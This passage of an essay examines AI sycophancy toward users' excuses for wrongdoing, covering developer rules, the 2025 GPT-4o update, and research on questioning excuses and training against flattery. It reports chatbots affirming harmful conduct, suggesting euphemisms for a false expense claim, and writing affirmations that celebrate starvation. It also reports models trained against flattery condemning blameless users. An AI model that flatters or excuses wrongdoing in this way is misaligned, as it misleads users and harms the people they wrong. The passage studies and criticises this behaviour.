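A refusal rule applies when a user asks for something an assistant should not provide, but most of the excuses researchers have recorded came in reply to harmless questions. For example, the user who left rubbish bags in a park asked whether it was wrong, a question any assistant should answer. Stricter refusal rules would not have improved the reply, but a stricter rule against flattery might have.

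Under OpenAI's February 2025 rule, models were to be a "firm sounding board" rather than a "sponge that doles out praise", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. In August 2026, the company also clarified how models should treat false or unsupported premises, according to the announcements copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). This clarification is relevant to excuses that a user slips into a question, such as the employee's "client dinner".

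The rules against preaching push in the other direction. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against both a flattering model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and a paternalistic one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI's example is a user about to send an angry email that he may later regret. The model can raise that possibility and help him think, but it should not treat its guess about what he will eventually want as his decision. Mowshowitz's summary is that the model should warn people when they are being foolish, then let them go ahead.

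A user's exception to a rule is easier to accept when the consequences fall on the user. Clubic describes another of the Spec's examples, in which a user has asked ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate pudding, the model checks once and orders it if he confirms that he wants to make an exception. He can suspend the rule because he set it for himself. The student who copies a signature is making an exception to a rule that protects other people, so her confirmation does not make it valid.

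The two kinds of rule do not conflict when a user asks for a moral opinion, since an honest answer is not a lecture, but they do when the user mentions the wrong in passing. If the student asks only how to align a scanned signature with the line on a form, an assistant trying to avoid preaching might explain only the formatting, and she might well take its silence as approval. Instructions to avoid moralizing could be one reason the models in Cheng and colleagues' study objected so rarely, although nobody has isolated their effect.

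Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to volunteer information that a user would probably want, which partly solves the problem. The student would presumably want to know that the university could reject the form or discipline her. Telling her this gives her a practical fact and leaves the decision to her. This approach works less well when the wrongdoer runs no risk and only someone else will suffer.

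OpenAI's latest revision could make flattery easier or harder to control. The company removed most of its detailed guidance on style, arguing that a model should adapt its manner to each person's preferences. Infobae reports that OpenAI treats users' feedback and context as the evidence of those preferences. The model is still required to be objective, so a user can have a warm assistant, but the warmth is not supposed to change its verdict. It may be difficult to train a model to be warm without also making it more approving, because a user's good rating of an answer that is both doesn't show which quality she liked.

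### The GPT-4o update of 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a notoriously sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, even though it already had a written rule against sycophancy. Users soon complained that the new version praised almost anything, and the company withdrew it within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI says the update was meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective, and promises to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

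ChatGPT went well beyond excessive praise when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. It wrote "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", a euphemism for starvation. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, repeats the exchange from Bloomberg. The reply endangered the user rather than someone else, so it falls outside wrongdoing in the usual sense, but a model that writes such euphemisms on request could also give a fraud a flattering name.

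OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The same article reports that the company had told its testers to focus on tone and style but had not explicitly told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI later explained in a longer account, discussed by Willison (2025), that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check.

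OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a series of newer models, but the episode remains the clearest case of a written rule failing because training rewarded something else and nobody was testing whether the model followed the rule.

### Developers' own measurements

OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Anthropic similarly warns in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude's answers might not always live up to the constitution's ideals.

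*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of how well models follow an earlier version of the Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%, so the failure rate fell by more than half. These figures are averages over rules on many subjects, including conflicting instructions, factual accuracy and style, so a model could do much better or worse on flattery than its overall score. OpenAI wrote both the rules and the tests.

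Anthropic has published figures on Claude's sycophancy from a study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance. Willison quotes the figures for the two subjects that Anthropic singled out as exceptions, spirituality (38% of conversations) and relationships (25%). The relationships figure is more relevant here because people discussing relationships often describe quarrels in which they may have been at fault.

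Anthropic counted a quarter of relationship conversations as sycophantic, which is a lot given that it tells Claude not to flatter anyone. But this figure isn't comparable to the 51% of condemned Reddit authors whom the models in Cheng and colleagues' study cleared, because Anthropic counted every kind of sycophancy, including in conversations where the user had done nothing wrong. Claude may also have praised a user's insight or agreed too readily with her view of her partner without excusing anything she did.

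OpenAI's most recent change concerns tone. On 29 October 2026, the day it published the new Spec, it updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to give shorter answers with less "overly flattering language", according to its release notes, as copied by Releasebot. The update applies to people who use ChatGPT free, on the cheaper Go plan or without signing in. Plus and Pro subscribers get it only after they use up their GPT-6 messages and ChatGPT switches them to another model. In *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, Tom's Guide expects fewer compliments such as "Excellent question!".

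Removing compliments may do little about justifications, since Cheng and colleagues found no sign that a warm tone makes affirming replies more persuasive. A reply such as "The claim is within normal practice" contains no flattery, and an employee may find it more convincing than praise. OpenAI's release notes give no figures on whether the updated model affirms users' conduct less often.

### Outside measurements

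Independent researchers have provided better evidence about moral advice, but it comes from older models. Cheng and colleagues finished testing in August 2025, before OpenAI released any version of GPT-6, and Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used models of about the same age. Köbis and colleagues gave prohibitions to even older models. Developers' own reports suggest some progress since then. Repeating the Reddit comparison on current models, with the same prompts and judge, would show how much of that progress extends to users who have wronged someone.

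According to Tom's Guide, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The complaint accuses the company of hiding features that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable in order to keep people, including minors, using it for longer. The allegations are unproven and concern flattery in general rather than justifications for wrongdoing, but the lawsuit could bring out internal test results that OpenAI would not otherwise publish.

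None of these measurements records which excuses an assistant gives. A compliance score does not distinguish an assistant that calls a fraud "creative expensing" from one that breaks some other rule, and a sycophancy rate does not separate euphemisms from compliments. They also don't test how an assistant responds when a user asks for a comparison that makes her act seem minor, or for a gentler word to use on a form. Researchers could model such a test on the signature case by putting all five requests to an assistant, varying whether the supervisor had agreed, and counting the techniques of neutralization in each answer.

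## Questioning an excuse without refusing to help

An assistant that refuses to word a false expense claim leaves the excuse behind the claim untouched. Suppose the employee writes: "My friend has just lost her job and I wanted to treat her. The firm will never miss £90. Can you word the claim so it passes as a client dinner?" Her message contains an appeal to higher loyalties, a denial of injury and a request for a euphemism. The assistant could reply in at least three ways:

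| Kind of answer | What the assistant writes | What the employee can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "It was kind of you to look after her, and firms budget for this sort of thing. Try 'relationship-building dinner with external contact'." | File the false claim, with ready wording and a new reason to think it fair |
| Refusal | "I can't help with that." | Write the false claim herself or ask another assistant, still believing that the firm will never miss the money |
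| Questioning | "I won't call her a client, because accounts would be paying for a meeting that never happened. Treating her was kind, but the firm would be paying without knowing it. Would you mind if a colleague did this with your team's budget? If your policy covers any personal meals, paste it in and I'll check. If it doesn't, I can help you ask your manager." | Claim honestly if the policy allows it, ask her manager, or pay for the dinner herself |

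The answer that questions the excuse also includes a refusal, because the assistant declines to call the friend a client. But the assistant tells the employee which part of her request is the problem and why, and helps her with the rest. She can still file the false claim.

### Matching the response to the excuse

Different excuses call for different replies. Each reply below is based on what the excuse does, but researchers have not yet tested these pairings as a set.

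| Response | Excuses it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State the missing facts, or ask for them | Denial of injury, displacement of responsibility | "Did your manager say the budget covers private dinners?" |
| Describe the act in plain words | Euphemistic labelling | "This would charge a private dinner to the firm as a business cost." |
| Give the other person's view | Denial of the victim, attribution of blame | "Your manager would be signing for a client who doesn't exist." |
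| Ask whether the user would accept the excuse from someone else | Advantageous comparison, condemnation of the condemners | "If a director said that others claim more, would that settle it for you?" |
| Help with an honest alternative | Necessity, postponement | "If you can't cover the bill, I can help you ask for an advance on your pay." |

Facts help only if they bear on the excuse. Mentioning the firm's annual profit would make £90 look even smaller. It is more useful for the employee to know that the money comes out of a budget her colleagues share. Plain words don't always help either, because calling it "stealing" already judges what she did, and she can reject that judgment without thinking about her actions.

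Asking the employee whether she would accept the excuse from someone else has some indirect support. In Dong and Bocian's experiment, people judged themselves more mildly when the AI system Delphi had approved a selfish choice, but they did not judge a stranger more mildly for having the same approval. By asking, the assistant encourages her to apply the same standard to herself and others. If she says she would accept the excuse, the assistant has learned something about her standards and needs another approach.

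### Removing excuses outside AI

For decades, criminologists have tried to remove excuses for crime. From the late 1970s, the British criminologist Ronald Clarke developed situational crime prevention, which involves changing the settings in which people offend rather than the offenders. Cornish and Clarke's 2003 list has 25 techniques in five groups. One group, removing excuses, consists of setting rules, posting instructions, alerting conscience, assisting compliance, and controlling drugs and alcohol.

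Litter bins are a standard example of assisting compliance. A bin in the park would have removed the excuse of the user who left rubbish bags on a branch. Similarly, an assistant that drafts an honest request for the employee to send to her manager removes her excuse that a false claim was her only option.

Appeals to conscience, such as asking for a signature on a customs declaration, have a weaker record. A 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar and colleagues, since retracted, seemed to show that people answer more honestly when they sign at the top of a form rather than at the end, and government agencies adopted the idea. In 2020, Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, including the original researchers, ran six new experiments with nearly 5,800 participants and found no benefit from signing at the top. General advice to be honest also made no detectable difference in the die-roll experiment by Leib and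 colleagues, so an assistant probably achieves little by reminding users that honesty matters.

Messages that address a particular excuse have done better. Barlow, Warkentin and colleagues (2018), in *Don't Even Think About It!*, showed full-time employees a security message and then a scenario, and asked whether they would follow the security policy in that scenario. The message explained why the policy mattered, said that other employees would not break it, argued against making excuses, or combined these. Arguing against excuses strongly reduced intentions to break the policy. Explaining the policy had a weak effect, and mentioning other employees had none. When the scenario suggested an excuse, only the argument against excuses worked.

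The same team had tested such messages on password rules in 2013, using three excuses: denial of injury, the metaphor of the ledger and necessity. The researchers varied the scenarios and compared messages that argued against the excuses with messages that warned of sanctions. The two kinds were about equally effective, and positive or negative wording made no difference.

These results suggest that an assistant should answer the employee's excuse instead of reciting the expenses policy. However, participants read the messages before they read the excuse, so the messages were more like a notice on the claim form than a reply to someone who has already made up her mind. Participants also reported only what they intended to do in an imaginary situation, and they may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for.

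### Assistants that push back

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week study that compared affirming, neutral and challenging assistants. The researchers made the challenging assistant by adding a hidden exchange in which a user asked it to point out flaws and contradictions. The affirming assistant's advice was less considerate of others and more focused on the user than the other two assistants' advice. People felt better straight after talking to the affirming assistant, but its effect on their emotional well-being over the three weeks was no different from that of the others. Pushback therefore seems to give users less comfort in the moment without making them unhappier over the three weeks.

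Questioning an excuse also loses the assistant some goodwill. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an assistant with an "objective" persona, an ordinary one and two sycophantic ones in everyday tasks. People rated the objective assistant 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, against 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary one. They rated the sycophantic assistants about as highly as the ordinary one.

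Some of that loss may come from tone, which an assistant can change without changing its verdict. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) studied conversational receptiveness, a way of disagreeing that shows the speaker has considered the other person's view. They had a language model reword answers that told Reddit posters they were in the wrong, making the answers more receptive while keeping the verdict. Each of 200 participants then compared the two versions for five posts.

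Rewording raised the ratings of human commenters' answers by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale, but those of models' answers by only 0.13, probably because these were already more receptive. Participants also thought the poster would be more likely to listen to the reworded answer. They preferred it even when they agreed the poster was in the wrong, so sympathy with the poster doesn't explain the result. But the participants were onlookers, and someone who has just been told she behaved badly may react differently. Nobody measured whether anyone changed their mind or apologized.

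Simply telling a model to be more receptive is risky. Isley and colleagues gave models the same conflict as the user's own story and as a neutral third-person account, then compared how much blame each version drew. They scored a pair 1 if the model was more lenient towards the user's own story, 0 if it was harsher, and ½ if the blame was equal. An average of 0.56 therefore means that lenient shifts outnumbered harsh ones by 12 percentage points:

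2 × 0.56 − 1 = 0.12

The same calculation gives these balances, where a negative number means that the model was harsher on the user's own story:

| Model | Before | Told to be more receptive | Judged first, then reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −6 points | +12 points | −4 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −2 points | +8 points | 0 points |

Both models became more lenient when they tried to judge and be receptive at once, but stayed close to their original judgement when they wrote an answer first and reworded it afterwards. An assistant could likewise decide whether the claim is false before it thinks about how to tell the employee.

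The rewording also supports the complaint in *FIGS* that ELEPHANT counts warmth as sycophancy. Rewording the human answers left their verdict unchanged in 97.9% of cases, yet common measures, including three from ELEPHANT, scored the reworded versions as more sycophantic.

### Training models to consider other people

Developers can also change what a model learns. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, argue that models flatter users partly because they think too little about everyone else. Their method has four steps:

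1. The model reads a user's message and lists other people whom the situation affects. For a researcher who wants to generate conference reviews with AI, these include the papers' authors and the person running the review process.
2. It writes ten possible answers, some of them from those people's points of view.
3. A frozen copy of the model plays each affected person, and the user, and accepts or vetoes the stance each answer takes.
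4. Training then favours answers that everyone accepts over answers that someone vetoes.

The method needs no human ratings and no stronger model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested it on four families of fairly small models, with these overall results:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Action endorsement rate for statements of harmful intent | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Reddit posters cleared although readers had condemned them | 75.0% | 34.1% |
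| Both sides cleared when each told the same conflict | 62.9% | 26.6% |
| Gap from people's action endorsement rate on general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |

Prompting the model to consider the people affected helped less than the full training. For Qwen3-8B, for example, the prompt cut the endorsement rate for harmful statements from 52% to 13%, and the full training cut it to 3%.

A model trained to stay neutral had a different problem. It took no position on 96% of the harmful statements, but it often accepted the user's framing and reassured them. When a user admitted cheating on his girlfriend, it told him that his feelings were valid and that hard times in a relationship didn't define his worth, which he could have taken as an excuse. The model trained to consider other people called cheating a betrayal of trust and told him to be honest with her.

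The training made the model too critical in some cases. On the Reddit posts, it wrongly condemned blameless posters more often than before, although its verdicts were more accurate overall. Its endorsement rate on general advice also fell with each round, from 83% to 70% to 45%, compared with about 50% for people. More rounds would probably produce a model that objects to nearly everything. At one stage, the model answered 27% of harmful statements as if it were someone in the story, for example by complaining of hurt feelings. Further training reduced this to 5%.

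Cruder methods can make an assistant agree too much or too little. *SWAY* (2026) found that an instruction not to be sycophantic made a Llama model agree with users more, while Claude Haiku and Claude Opus became more likely to disagree. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that methods for making models resist unsupported pressure often made them worse at changing an answer in response to real evidence. That work did not concern moral advice, but the same fault would matter there. If the employee pastes in a policy that allows her one personal dinner a year, the assistant should drop its objection.

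All these tests examined only the models' answers, so it remains unknown whether a user who gets such an answer is more likely to apologize or withdraw a claim.

### Objections and replies

An adult who asks for help with a form may resent moral guidance, and developers already tell their models not to preach. An assistant that questions an excuse can avoid preaching partly by being brief. It responds to an excuse the employee offered, withholds only the false description, and leaves the decision to her. But "Would you mind if a colleague did this?" has an obvious expected answer, and a string of such questions amounts to a lecture. Once she has heard the point, the assistant should give her whatever honest help she wants.

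People also disagree about what is wrong. In the experiment by Isley and colleagues, participants thought the poster was not in the wrong 27% of the time, even though the top Reddit comment and the model had both condemned the poster. An assistant can avoid some of this difficulty by asking about the user's own standard, which is what a neutralization suspends. Where other people rely on a shared rule, such as an expenses policy, the assistant can point to that rule without claiming moral authority.

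People may accept an AI system in this role. Across five studies, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) found that consumers rated AI systems above humans at upholding rules that others had set, because they saw no ulterior motives in the AI systems. But those consumers were judging how organizations use AI, and they may feel differently when an AI system is correcting them.

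Sometimes the rule is at fault. A nurse who shares her password because the system locks out the night shift has an excuse that her hospital ought to hear. Treating every reason for breaking a rule as a neutralization would hide such problems. An assistant could help the nurse report the lockout.

An assistant has only the user's account and can't check it with the other person. In *ASIDE* (2026), a study of couples' conflicts, one participant said her partner's AI "kept exaggerating and deepening the conflict" after receiving only his account. Asking an assistant to supply the missing view doesn't fully solve this, because it may invent one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated people may reflect stereotypes. Judging first-person and third-person versions of a story even-handedly doesn't solve it either, since both contain the facts the user chose to include.

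Asking the user a question is safer than making an assertion, because a question such as "What would she say happened?" can bring out facts that the assistant would otherwise have to guess. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* proposes a similar interview style, in which the model helps users reason before it takes a view, but does not test it. A user can still lie in reply, so the assistant should say which facts its opinion depends on.

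Questions can do harm when the user is the one who was wronged. Someone who feels guilty for leaving an abusive partner doesn't need an assistant to explain the partner's point of view. This risk is real, since there is evidence that training against sycophancy leads models to condemn more blameless people. An assistant can reduce it by questioning self-blame as readily as excuses. It can ask "Would you blame a friend for leaving?", which is the same test it put to the employee, and here the honest answer relieves guilt. Timing matters too, as a participant in *ASIDE* suggested by wanting an assistant to acknowledge emotion first and introduce the other person's view only after the user had calmed down.

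The commercial objection is that users will leave for a more agreeable product. When 500 people tried an affirming, a neutral and a challenging assistant, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming one, mainly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely to cite useful advice as a reason than people who preferred one of the other assistants. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) also found that some users valued ChatGPT's support, while others complained that they couldn't trust its feedback because it would validate any position. Some users therefore want candour, and more might want it if the assistant's tone were more receptive.

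That demand probably comes least from people looking for an excuse. The employee can take her question to another assistant in under a minute. If that one calls the dinner "relationship-building", the first assistant's developer loses a customer because of its restraint, and the employee's firm still loses £90.
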